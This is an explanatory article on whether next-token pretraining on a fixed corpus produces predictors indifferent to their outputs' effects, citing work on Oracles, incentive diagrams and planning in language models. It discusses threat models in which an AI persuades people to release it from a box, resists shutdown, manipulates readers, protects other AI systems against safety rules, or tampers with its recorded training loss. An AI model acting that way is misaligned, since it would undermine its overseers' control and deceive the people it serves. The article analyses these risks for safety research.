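# Does next-token pretraining produce predictors that are indifferent to the effects of their outputs?

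## What does it mean for a language model to be indifferent to its effects?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by tuning a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, until it predicts existing writing well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. The outputs of such a system have effects when people take its advice, run its code or write back. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a network that has only learned to predict would choose its outputs to bring about those effects. An *indifferent predictor* is a model that never does so, though it may be able to forecast what effects its outputs will have.

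### How a model learns to predict text

Software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A large model typically has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and it processes every document as a sequence of these tokens.

The network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. After "the cat sat on the", it might assign most of the probability to "mat", some to "sofa" and almost none to "of". Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a predictor of single tokens also implicitly models essays, proofs and conversations.

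The standard measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. If "mat" follows a given context 70 per cent of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Cross-entropy is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, as long as the report does not influence the outcome.

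The training software tunes the parameters by *gradient descent*. For each batch of text, it calculates how slightly changing each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

This first stage is *next-token pretraining*. The text is a *fixed corpus* if people collected it beforehand and the network's outputs during training cannot alter it. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text it gets in whatever manner the text suggests. Developers then turn it into an assistant or an agent through *post-training*, which is more training on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), on human judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training), or on rewards for outputs that succeed at a task (reinforcement learning).

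During pretraining, a network's predictions do not affect the text it receives as input. Suppose it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.9 and the next word in the document is "mat". The loss is high and gradient descent adjusts the weights, but the input for the next prediction is still "the cat sat on the mat". Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, use the established name *teacher-forcing* for this and contrast it with *autoregression*, in which software draws a token from the trained network's distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. If it draws "sofa", the network continues a story with a sofa in it. The common criticism that errors compound applies only to autoregression. With an error rate of 0.01 per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 0.86, but in teacher-forced training wrong guesses never enter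 the input.

Bachmann and Nagarajan care about this because they want to know whether next-token training can teach planning. It also matters for indifference, because a model's outputs can affect its own later inputs only when the model is in use, and they now do so a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains to "reasoning systems", which generate intermediate steps before a final answer, so much of the input to that answer is text the system wrote itself.

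### What "myopic" can mean

Writers on AI safety often call next-token predictors *myopic*, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

Any good predictor thinks about the future, although some people use "indifferent" to mean that a model does not. *Self-Supervised Learning & Manipulative Predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) gives the example of "I bought ___", where whether the next word is "a" or "an" depends on the word after that. A network that predicts a chess master's next move well has probably had to work out some of the opponent's possible replies.

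Others mean that the model's computation serves only its next prediction and would never sacrifice accuracy there to improve later predictions. This is a poor description of transformers, the network design behind most large language models. Later predictions use internal results from earlier positions, so gradient descent tunes the computation at each position to improve both the prediction made there and later ones.

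A model is *consequence-blind* if its output does not depend on what the output will cause. Such a model can still have foresight: it could look ten moves ahead on a chessboard and prepare for a paragraph it has yet to reach. Preparing for a hard passage that is coming anyway takes only foresight, whereas making the passage easier takes influence over the text and a tendency to use it. People overlook this difference when they suggest that a text predictor must want predictable text and will therefore write dull sentences that are easy to continue. The dispute over indifference is about whether pretraining produces a tendency to use such influence.

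### Blind training and indifferent models

It also matters what exactly is supposed to be blind, the training or the model. Training is *consequence-blind* when no update to the parameters depends on what the model's outputs cause. Anyone with access to the code and the data can check this. Whether the trained model is indifferent is a question about the network that comes out, and the training code doesn't settle it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyse the case where a learned model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches among possible outputs for those that do best by some internal objective. That objective need not match the loss that gradient descent was lowering. A spelling test has no questions about politics, but people who pass it may still have political ambitions. (The comparison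 is a little unfair to neural networks, since the candidates brought their ambitions with them and a network starts from random numbers.)

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their proposed system, Scientist AI, on the distinction between making honest predictions about agents and the consequences of actions and making predictions to influence outcomes. They call a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They hope to make Scientist AI's predictor disinterested through *consequence-invariance*, a rule that no training signal or model selection may depend on the effects of deployed predictions. They don't claim that the rule is enough alone. Their safety argument also depends on dangerous predictors being rare at every level of the loss, and on training not concentrating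 on them by accident.

They also suggest that aiming would be visible from the outside as a system reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would reach only with vanishing probability. By that standard, a long run of answers that all push in the same unlikely direction would be evidence of aiming, but one persuasive sentence would not, since any predictor of human writing will sometimes produce persuasive sentences.

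A hypothetical case from Byrnes illustrates the difference between predicting an effect and choosing an output to produce it. An operator asks a system to fill the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___", and then trains it further on journal articles about whatever material it named. In this example, articles on pyrite tend to be confusing nonsense, while articles on hematite are clear and easy to predict. A capable system may well be able to predict correctly that naming pyrite leads to hard text and naming hematite leads to easy text.

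Suppose that everything people have written about solar cells supports a probability of 0.6 for pyrite and 0.2 for hematite. An indifferent predictor gives those probabilities, and it still gives them if the operator changes the arrangement so that the same articles arrive whatever the answer. An *outcome-sensitive* system gives hematite a higher probability because easy reading would follow, and the extra probability disappears once the answer no longer controls the reading. Both systems have the same information about pyrite, hematite and the operator, but the expected effect helps determine the answer only in the outcome-sensitive system.

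Byrnes worried that a system might drift into the second pattern without anyone intending it, by choosing the most coherent overall story, including the follow-up articles. The commenter interstice objected that this would be a mistake in reasoning, because if a confusing article is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", the confusion is no reason to doubt that answer. Byrnes agreed but still thought practical systems might make the mistake, because they rely on rough heuristics. The example is simple because naming pyrite does not change which material belongs in the blank. A published forecast of a bank run, however, may start the run, so even a predictor that is indifferent to its effects has to take its own influence into account.

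### Where the question came from

The question predates large language models and began with proposals for *Oracle AI*, which *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky had already doubted that this precaution would really restrict a powerful system. He argued that question-answering only seems separable from the optimization that produces the answers.

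*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a simple model. The Oracle maximises reward and can affect the world only through its answers. At least one available answer would eventually persuade people to let it out of its box. Because escape brings the highest possible reward, the Oracle gives that answer, however strong the box is.

One of their remedies is the *counterfactual Oracle*. With some small probability an "erasure" occurs: an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer against it. In every other case the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

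$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. Manipulation cannot pay under this rule. Whenever the answer earns a score nobody reads it, and whenever somebody reads it there is no score to earn. The Oracle does best by giving the value it expects $F$ to have if nobody ever sees the answer.

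Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a system that already had a goal and tried to make manipulation useless for achieving it. Self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, suggested that one might build a capable system without giving it a goal. Byrnes took up this idea in 2019. He defined an *interactive environment* as one where a system's inputs depend on its previous outputs or internal states, and observed that language-model training was not one, because the documents had been downloaded beforehand and arrived in a predetermined order. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms, it is as if every answer the network gives in pretraining were erased.

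GPT-3 made the question less hypothetical. In 2022, contributors to online alignment forums began to describe models like it as *simulators*. They compared the network to the laws of physics, and the people and agents in its text to the things that move according to those laws. A *simulated character* can have plans without the network that predicts it having the same plans. The term "consequence-blindness" followed in 2023, when forum contributors distinguished it from the other meanings "myopia" had acquired.

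### Why indifference would matter

Much of the classic case for worrying about advanced AI rests on instrumental goals. As Bengio and colleagues restate it, self-preservation and power-seeking are useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable system with a goal will tend to acquire them. Even a system whose goal was to predict text accurately would have reason to get more computing power, push people to supply text that is easier to predict, and prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not make predictions while off.

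Every step of that argument requires a system that prefers some outcomes to others and selects its outputs accordingly. An indifferent predictor doesn't do this, so it has no reason to manipulate its readers, resist shutdown or gather resources, even if it can describe in detail how another system would do these things. Bengio and colleagues want to use such a predictor as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail should be indifferent because one that preferred some outcomes might understate the harm of whatever it favoured. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts indifferent predictors with current frontier models, whose training rewards predictions according to their downstream effects.

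An indifferent predictor can still write harmful text. Given a blackmailer's half-finished letter, it will finish the letter competently, and if someone sends it, the letter will work as well as any other. The aim of the letter belongs to the blackmailer being imitated, not to the predictor. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that pretraining on human writing leads models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. *AI Safety* offers the same explanation for some cases of "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. If that is right, those cases don't show that the underlying predictor has preferences about outcomes, though an operator trying to shut the system down would face much the same resistance either way.

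## Why does training on a fixed corpus not reward influence?

Pretraining scores a network on text that stays the same whatever the network outputs, so the effects of its outputs cannot lower its loss. For example, it cannot lower its loss by steering the text towards something easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an Alignment Forum post by the pseudonymous contributor janus (2023), calls the training goal consequence-blind for this reason.

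### The derivation

1. Treat the corpus as a probability distribution $D$ over documents, and write $p_\theta$ for the predictions of a network with parameters $\theta$. A document $x$ is a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. The expected loss on a document is
$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

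2. The parameters appear in this formula only inside $p_\theta$. They do not appear in $D$. The contexts $x_{<t}$ also come from $D$, since teacher-forcing always supplies the real preceding tokens.

3. Suppose for a moment that the text did depend on the network, so that documents came from a distribution $D_\theta$. With $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the loss on document $x$, the gradient would be
$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\theta}[\ell_\theta(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{prediction term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log D_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{text term}}.$$
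Following the prediction term downhill makes the network better at predicting whatever text there is. Following the text term downhill makes low-loss text more common, which is exactly a reward for influence. With a fixed corpus, $\nabla_\theta \log D(x) = 0$ and the text term vanishes.

4. Now group the loss by context. If $D(c)$ is the expected number of times that context $c$ occurs in a document, then
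$$L(\theta) = \sum_c D(c)\,\Big[H\big(D(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big].$$
The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the next token is, even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match.

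5. Only the KL part contains $\theta$. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a predictor that reports the true conditional probability of every next token, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c) = D(\cdot \mid c)$, in every context that occurs in the corpus.

To make the text easier to predict, a network would have to make hard contexts rarer, which means changing $D(c)$, or make their continuations less random, which means changing $H$, but the corpus determines both.

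Step 5 is an idealisation. A real network has too few parameters to match every context exactly, so its predictions are compromises between contexts. Developers would also rather it learned the patterns behind the documents than memorised the documents. Step 3 does not depend on this idealisation. It holds for a network of any size at any point in training, including near the start, when the network's predictions are very bad.

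### A corpus of two-token documents

Suppose every document in a corpus has two tokens. The first is A in 60 per cent of documents and B in the other 40 per cent. The second is w, x, y or z with equal probability if the first is A, and always x if the first is B.

A network that has learned these frequencies has an average loss of 0.67 nats on the first token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). On the second token, its loss is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ after A and zero after B, for an average of $0.6 \times 1.39 \approx 0.83$.

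Documents that start with B are easier to predict. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 0.99 to make the next token easier. In the 60 per cent of documents that start with A, the first-token loss is then $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.61$, which raises the average first-token loss from 0.67 to 2.77. The average second-token loss stays at 0.83, because the software takes the context from the corpus, where A still comes first 60 per cent of the time.

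The situation changes if the context includes a token drawn from the network's own probabilities. Suppose software draws the first token this way, and a person then writes the second according to the same pattern as before. The software could score this in at least two ways. It could still score the first token against the corpus and use the drawn token only as context for the second, or it could score the network on the whole resulting text, including the drawn token. The total loss for both tokens is as follows.

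| Probability on B | All text from the corpus | First token scored on the corpus, second follows the network's own token | Both tokens scored on the network's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.69 | 1.68 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 3.60 | 2.78 | 0.07 |

When all the text comes from the corpus, the best probability to put on B is its true frequency, 0.40. In the mixed arrangement the best probability is about 0.69, where a slight further increase would raise the loss on the first token as much as it lowered the loss on the second. That network would be a fairly good predictor with a bias towards text that is easy to predict, and the bias might be hard to detect. When the network is scored entirely on its own text, no corpus text penalizes the distortion, so it should produce B every time. Some of that gain comes from certainty about the first token, which a network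 that always produced A would also have. But putting 0.99 on A gives a total loss of 1.43, against 0.07 for B, so nearly all the advantage comes from the second token being easier to predict after B.

Caspar Oesterheld gave a similar example in a comment under janus's post. In his model one component, $g_1$, predicts a value $z_1$, and another, $g_2$, predicts a later value $z_2$ from the true $z_1$. Training does not push $g_1$ to predict 0 more often, even though $z_2$ is trivial when $z_1 = 0$ and complicated when $z_1 = 1$.

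He also considered whether $g_1$ might learn to hide information for $g_2$ in its output. Suppose $z_1$ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, $z_2$ is the eleventh, and $g_2$ is too small to compute it without help. If $g_1$ output 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, placed in the decimals, $g_2$ could add the two numbers to get $z_2$. But in training $g_2$ receives the true value, 55, instead of $g_1$'s output, so the 34 never reaches it, and the extra decimals only make $g_1$ less accurate.

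Even where influence would lower the loss, a network can learn it by gradient descent only if the updates take account of it. In the two arrangements where the network supplies its own context, the software would have to calculate the text term from step 3. If it drew a token, treated that token as given and differentiated only the later loss, the average update would not move the first prediction towards B. Oesterheld makes the related point that $g_1$'s own parameters get no signal from the loss on $z_2$, even if $g_2$ receives $g_1$'s output. He adds that a component shared by both predictions could come under pressure to exert influence if the software differentiated through the whole chain.

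### The missing arrow

Researchers who study incentives reach the same conclusion with graphs. A *causal influence diagram* has one node for a system's decision, one for its utility, and others for whatever else matters, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when a system can affect its utility through some variable. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility.

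They apply this to a system that recommends posts to get clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more polarised and therefore more predictable. Whether it does depends on how strong these effects are. If either effect were absent, the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions, however strong the other was.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that a system can gain from influencing a variable only if one path runs from its decision to the variable and another from the variable to its utility. In pretraining, the decision is the network's probabilities and the utility is a low loss. The corpus affects the loss, but the probabilities do not affect the corpus. The probabilities may well affect the mood of an engineer who is watching the run, but that mood does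 not affect the loss, at least as long as the engineer leaves the run alone.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result about intention. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If the utility is the pretraining loss, no effect on the outside world can meet this condition. But the theorem takes the agent's utility as given, so it doesn't show whether a trained network pursues its training loss, or anything else.

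That question matters as soon as training stops. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, with no arrow from the system's answer to the correct one. Next-token pretraining has the same structure, with the next token as the correct answer. Everitt and colleagues say that a deployed system will keep acting "as if" its answer had no effect on the correct one, whether or not it does. That claim goes further than the diagram. After training, the parameters no longer change and no more reward arrives, so the system's utility is, in their words, "a kind of fiction", useful for predicting behaviour if the system goes on acting as it did in training. It seems sensible to expect this of a base model by default, but the derivation above does not guarantee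 that the network will generalise this way.

If pretraining does produce a model that ignores the effects of its own outputs, that model will be miscalibrated, as janus notes, because its outputs do have effects when it is used. janus thinks the same property probably makes alignment easier, so the miscalibration seems worth accepting for anyone whose main worry is manipulation.

### Settled answers and open ones

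Byrnes, who came up with the pyrite and hematite case, describes the independence of the text as a matter of timing. His 2021 post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* uses *prediction* for a guess about something that has not happened yet, such as who will win tomorrow's game, and *postdiction* for a guess about something already settled, such as the answer printed at the back of a book. By this definition, GPT-3 learned by postdiction, because somebody had probably written the next word years before the software hid it from the model.

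Learning from real predictions takes a different procedure. Byrnes imagines boarding a train at 8:00 that should arrive at 9:00 and predicting that it will be early, but it arrives at 9:15. To learn from the error as a prediction, he would have to work out what he should have thought at 8:00, using only what he knew then. He believes that people rarely manage this, and that both brains and language models become good at prediction as a by-product of a lot of postdiction. A base model can therefore forecast next year's election even though none of its parameter updates came from a forecast.

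The distinction matters because an answer that isn't yet fixed can sometimes depend on the guess. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe a system that forecasts share prices online, where traders act on each forecast before the software records the price. If traders trust the system enough, a forecast that a company will be worthless within a week may bankrupt it, which makes the forecast accurate and earns it the top score. A guess about a word in an old document cannot change that word.

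Timing is only a proxy for whether a guess can influence the answer. A reader of Byrnes's post observed that this influence is what matters, and that some predictions are as harmless in this respect as postdictions. For example, a network trained to forecast eclipses would be predicting future events, but its forecasts could not affect them. The counterfactual Oracle also predicts future events, and it prevents influence by keeping every scored prediction hidden. Byrnes suspects that postdiction is safer, because a hidden prediction could leak through some side channel and affect the event. With old text, checking the dates is mostly enough to rule out influence.

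### The loss as written and the loss as recorded

During training, the corpus is stored in the memory of the same hardware that runs the network. In an attack called *row-hammer*, a program repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip, fast enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows. If running the network with certain parameter values happened to do this, and the flipped bits changed the recorded loss to zero, the loss would depend on a physical side effect of the network's computation even though the corpus was fixed.

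Byrnes argues that the usual training method would not exploit this. A reader objected that if tampering improves the loss, the gradient will push towards tampering. Byrnes replied by distinguishing the loss as the program defines it, $f(\theta)$, from the loss that the hardware records, $F(\theta)$. They agree almost everywhere and differ only where running the network corrupts the memory. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to get the gradient, applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation in the program. The program has no step for flipping bits in the next row, so backpropagation calculates $\nabla f$ and not $\nabla F$.

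Suppose that at some setting of the parameters the honest loss $f$ is 3.0, but tampering brings the recorded loss $F$ down to 0. Backpropagation still follows the slope of $f$ at that point, so the next update moves the parameters in the direction that improves the honest predictions, whether or not this preserves the tampering. Byrnes thinks training is as likely to lose the tampering as to keep and refine it.

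Trial and error, by contrast, searches on $F$. A program that changes the parameters at random and keeps any change that lowers the recorded loss would keep a successful tampering strategy and then search for better versions. *Numerical differentiation* has the same weakness. It changes each parameter slightly, runs the network again and measures the change in the recorded loss, so it finds the slope of $F$. For a network with a million parameters, it needs 1,000,001 runs to get one gradient, while backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to use backpropagation, which is also the safer method.

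This protection is incomplete. Byrnes concedes that corrupted memory could garble the gradient calculation, though he doubts that the garbling would become entrenched and lead to more reliable ways of garbling. The argument also covers only the updates within a run. Developers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training, and if they keep the one with the lowest recorded loss, they are doing a small amount of trial and error on $F$. Picking one checkpoint from a few dozen is very weak selection compared with the many updates of a training run, and it would matter only if one of those checkpoints were already tampering.

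### What the argument proves and what it assumes

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says that training gives an incentive for a behaviour if a model that lacks it would score better by doing it a little, and better still by doing it more. On this definition, the argument proves that pretraining on a fixed corpus gives no incentive for influence, because the effects of the model's outputs contribute nothing to any update. In the two-token corpus, even the first small step towards B makes the loss worse.

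Pretraining does reward knowledge about influence. The corpus contains advertisements, propaganda and histories of bank runs, and a network that represents how these work will predict them better. Bengio and colleagues allow even Scientist AI's training objective to include future outcomes, but only as things to predict.

The absence of a reward for influence also does not imply a penalty against it. Suppose two networks give identical probabilities in every context the corpus contains, but in some conversation unlike anything in the corpus, one would try to talk the user into something and the other would not. Their losses are equal, because a context that never occurs has $D(c) = 0$ in step 4 and contributes nothing. Nearly all long conversations with users after release are contexts of this kind. Training on other text may still shape what a network does in them, through the general patterns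 it has learned, but the derivation does not show which patterns those are, or whether a network can acquire goals that training never rewarded.

The proof requires the text to be independent of the model. Nothing the network outputs during a training run may change which documents it sees or what they contain. Strictly speaking, choosing the next batch according to the network's current errors would break this condition. Documents that older models wrote do not break it, because the new network had no influence on them, though feedback from one generation of models to the next complicates the argument. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by limiting their claim to a single run on a fixed dataset. People may later observe the effects of the deployed predictions and add those observations to a larger dataset, but that dataset is for a later run, so the current predictor gets no reward for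 trying to manipulate it.

The argument also requires that developers not select models by their results. The derivation covers only gradients, and developers make other choices too. The consequence-invariance rule that Bengio and colleagues propose therefore applies to the choice of checkpoint as well as the objective and the updates. It rules out selecting for predicted or desired consequences as well as real ones. For example, a company could train ten networks on the same old text, with a correctly implemented next-token loss, and release the one whose trial users came back most often. Every update would be consequence-blind, but the company would still have chosen the model for its effect on people.

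## Is preparing for later tokens a form of steering?

Models that output one token at a time can still plan ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often represents the last word of the second line internally before it outputs the first word of that line. Some people conclude that such a model can't be indifferent, because it seems to choose its words to set up later ones.

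Pretraining rewards a network for computing something early that it will need for later tokens, even if this makes its next prediction somewhat worse. That is different from steering, which would mean outputting a token because it will make later tokens easier to predict.

### How later losses shape earlier computation

At each position in a text, a transformer computes a series of internal vectors called *hidden states* and converts the last of them into probabilities for the next token. Through a mechanism called *attention*, it can also use hidden states from earlier positions. The hidden states at position 5 therefore contribute to the prediction at that position and are available for later predictions, such as those at positions 6, 7 and 60.

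Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show the effect by treating each position $i$ as if it had its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_i$, with all the copies equal. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

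The terms with $j = i$ tune the computation at a position for its own prediction. The terms with $j > i$, which they call *off-diagonal*, tune it for later predictions. janus gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". A model starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location will matter only later, if at all.

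With unlimited capacity, a network could prepare for later tokens without making its next prediction worse, and the predictor that does best on each token would also do best on the whole passage. But a real network has a fixed amount of computation per position, so work for later tokens can leave less for the next one. Training then finds a compromise that lowers the total loss but may make the next prediction slightly worse.

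The off-diagonal terms all belong to the prediction term. They pass through hidden states, which depend on the parameters. The tokens still come from the corpus, so the text term in the gradient is still zero, as in the previous section.

### A shared encoder and two predictions

Oesterheld's model has a third part, an encoder $f$, which turns an input $x$ into an internal representation that $g_1$ uses to predict $z_1$ and $g_2$ uses to predict $z_2$. $g_1$ and $g_2$ each train only on their own loss, but $f$ trains on both. If $f$ is small, training will sometimes reduce accuracy on $z_1$ to improve accuracy on $z_2$.

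Suppose $x$ consists of two independent coin flips, $a$ and $b$, and $f(x)$ can store only one of them. The first token is H or T, and it matches $a$ 80 per cent of the time. After H, the second token is always a full stop. After T, it is one of four equally likely letters, and knowing $b$ narrows these to two.

Passing on $a$ would reduce the average loss on the first token from 0.69 to 0.50, while passing on $b$ would reduce it on the second from 0.69 to 0.35. The second reduction is larger, so training favours $b$, and $g_1$ has to give H and T a probability of 0.5 each. The prediction of the first token is worse than it could have been because the encoder is preparing for the second.

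The remaining loss of 0.35 on the second token comes entirely from documents where T comes first. As with B in the two-token corpus, extra probability on H would not make those documents rarer and would only raise the loss on the first token. So training gives $g_1$ less information but doesn't bias it towards H, and 0.5 is still the calibrated prediction given what the encoder passes on. As Oesterheld warned, that could change if training fed $g_1$'s prediction to $g_2$ and differentiated through it.

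Preparing for later tokens can leave a network with computations that are useful only if the text goes a certain way. If a network has prepared for "rabbit" and the poet wrote "habit", some of that work is wasted, and the loss would have been lower if the poet had written "rabbit". But nothing the network outputs can change the poem, so training can only make the preparation better match what poets write.

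### Training without the preparation

Researchers can measure how much a network prepares for later tokens by comparing it with one whose training doesn't reward preparation. They train the second network with a *stop-gradient*, which makes backpropagation treat a value as a constant, wherever attention reads from an earlier position. This removes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions can still use what earlier positions computed, but their losses no longer tune that computation.

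Wu and colleagues call this *myopic training* and use it to compare two explanations of why earlier hidden states are useful later. In *pre-caching*, the network computes features for later use even if they don't help with the present prediction. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to be useful later. Myopic training can produce breadcrumbs, but it does not reward pre-caching.

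They first built a task that needs pre-caching. At each position, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The right answer is $x_n$ when the switch is off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help there, but it saves work at the next ten positions. The ordinary network learned to compute it in advance. When the switch was on 30 per cent of the time, its scaled error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The ordinary network also did far better when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, even though about nine in ten of the values it computed in advance then went unused.

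This is a very clear case of preparing without steering. The network prepared for later positions even though no output could have made them easier, in training or afterwards, because each number is an independent random draw.

Predicting ordinary language requires much less preparation for later tokens, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a third that had no access to earlier positions 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept most of the benefit of context without any incentive to prepare. It predicted better than the ordinary network at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but soon did worse.

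A further test measured how much accuracy on the current prediction the ordinary network gave up to prepare for later tokens. A new network received the ordinary network's hidden states for all earlier positions and had to make only the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

Myopic training seems to hurt performance more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the performance gap between the two widened as the models grew. These runs started from ordinarily trained checkpoints, so the gaps may differ from those between networks trained from scratch. The post by janus describes an informal comparison with the same pattern. Researchers at the company Conjecture trained four ordinary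 transformers and four with stop-gradients, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. The stop-gradients hurt performance very little at the smallest size and more at larger ones. Janus gives no figures and warns readers not to treat the result as strong evidence.

All these language models were base models, so preparation doesn't require post-training. They are also tiny by current standards, so extrapolating from them to a frontier model would be risky.

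Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic transformers might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute at a position would serve the next token. The gain in interpretability seems plausible. But a stop-gradient does little to make a predictor indifferent to the effects of its outputs, because training on a fixed corpus already gave no reward for steering.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

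Preparation in hidden states is invisible from outside, but planning can also change the words a model outputs. Consider the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", followed by "a" or "an". As in Byrnes's "I bought ___", a good predictor has to work out the likely nouns first:

$$P(\text{an} \mid c) = \sum_w P(\text{an}, w \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $w$ is the word after the article. If writers continue with "an accountant" 70 per cent of the time and "a bookkeeper" the other 30 per cent, the best probability for "an" is 0.7. A model that steered might give it 0.9 because sentences about accountants are easier to continue. Both models look ahead to "accountant". Only the second lets the ease of what follows change its answer.

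Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this sentence and others like it on five post-trained Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Hanna and Ameisen also found *features* (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) in the models that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, whereas amplifying random features didn't help.

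Rhyming requires planning further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

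Human poets choose their middle words with the rhyme in mind, so anyone predicting those words has to guess the rhyme too. Writing "like" in order to reach "rabbit" can therefore look like steering even if the model is only predicting. The calculation is the same as for "an", over a longer distance. These experiments change internal features and observe which words follow. That is a good test of planning, but it can't distinguish an accurate forecast of a poet's plan from a preference about how the poem goes. To detect steering, researchers would have to check whether a model favours certain rhymes more than human poets do in comparable poems, and whether the excess depends on what the choice makes easier.

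Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a post-trained model, so its planning might not come from pretraining at all. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of openly available models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took second lines that the models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the ending. Every model, including the base models, produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle words must have been leading towards it. Planning scores were higher after post-training, but so was the ability to rhyme, and the two were correlated.

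Other results suggest that the plans are often shallow. Hanna and Ameisen found that even their larger models seldom adjusted the middle of a line to suit a rhyme they had identified. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why planning is easy to overestimate. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's completions switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, because these models were still relying on the rhyme word in the first line. In ordinary text, the classifiers predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess from overall word frequencies.

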